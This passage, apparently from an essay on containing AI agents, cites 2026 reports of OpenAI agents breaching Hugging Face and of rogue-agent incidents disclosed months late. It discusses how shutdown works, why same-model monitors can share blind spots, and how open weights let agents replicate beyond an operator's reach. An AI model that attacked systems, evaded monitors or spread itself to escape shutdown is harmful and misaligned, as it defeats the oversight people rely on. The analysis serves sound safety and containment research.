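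The record of detecting and responding to agent incidents is mixed so far. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs before the breach, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company did not know about the attack while it was happening. Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) describes two further incidents that the company rated "critical" but did not discover or disclose until months later. Hugging Face seems to have reacted faster. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) reports that when OpenAI asked for the stolen credentials to be revoked, it learned that they had already been revoked.

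Once an operator does notice, it can stop all the agents on its own servers at once, however many there are. The model's constant loss rate leaves out this option, so today's commercial agents are easier to contain than the equations imply. Copies also share weaknesses, so a fix that stops one may stop the rest. But if a developer uses the same AI model to monitor its agents, the monitor may miss what the agents miss.

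If agents run a model with published weights on other people's machines, an operator can't shut them all down at once. Defenders would have to find and clean each machine, and any they missed could restart the population. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists obtaining a model's weights as one of four abilities an agent would need to replicate in the wild, and publishing the weights removes that obstacle.
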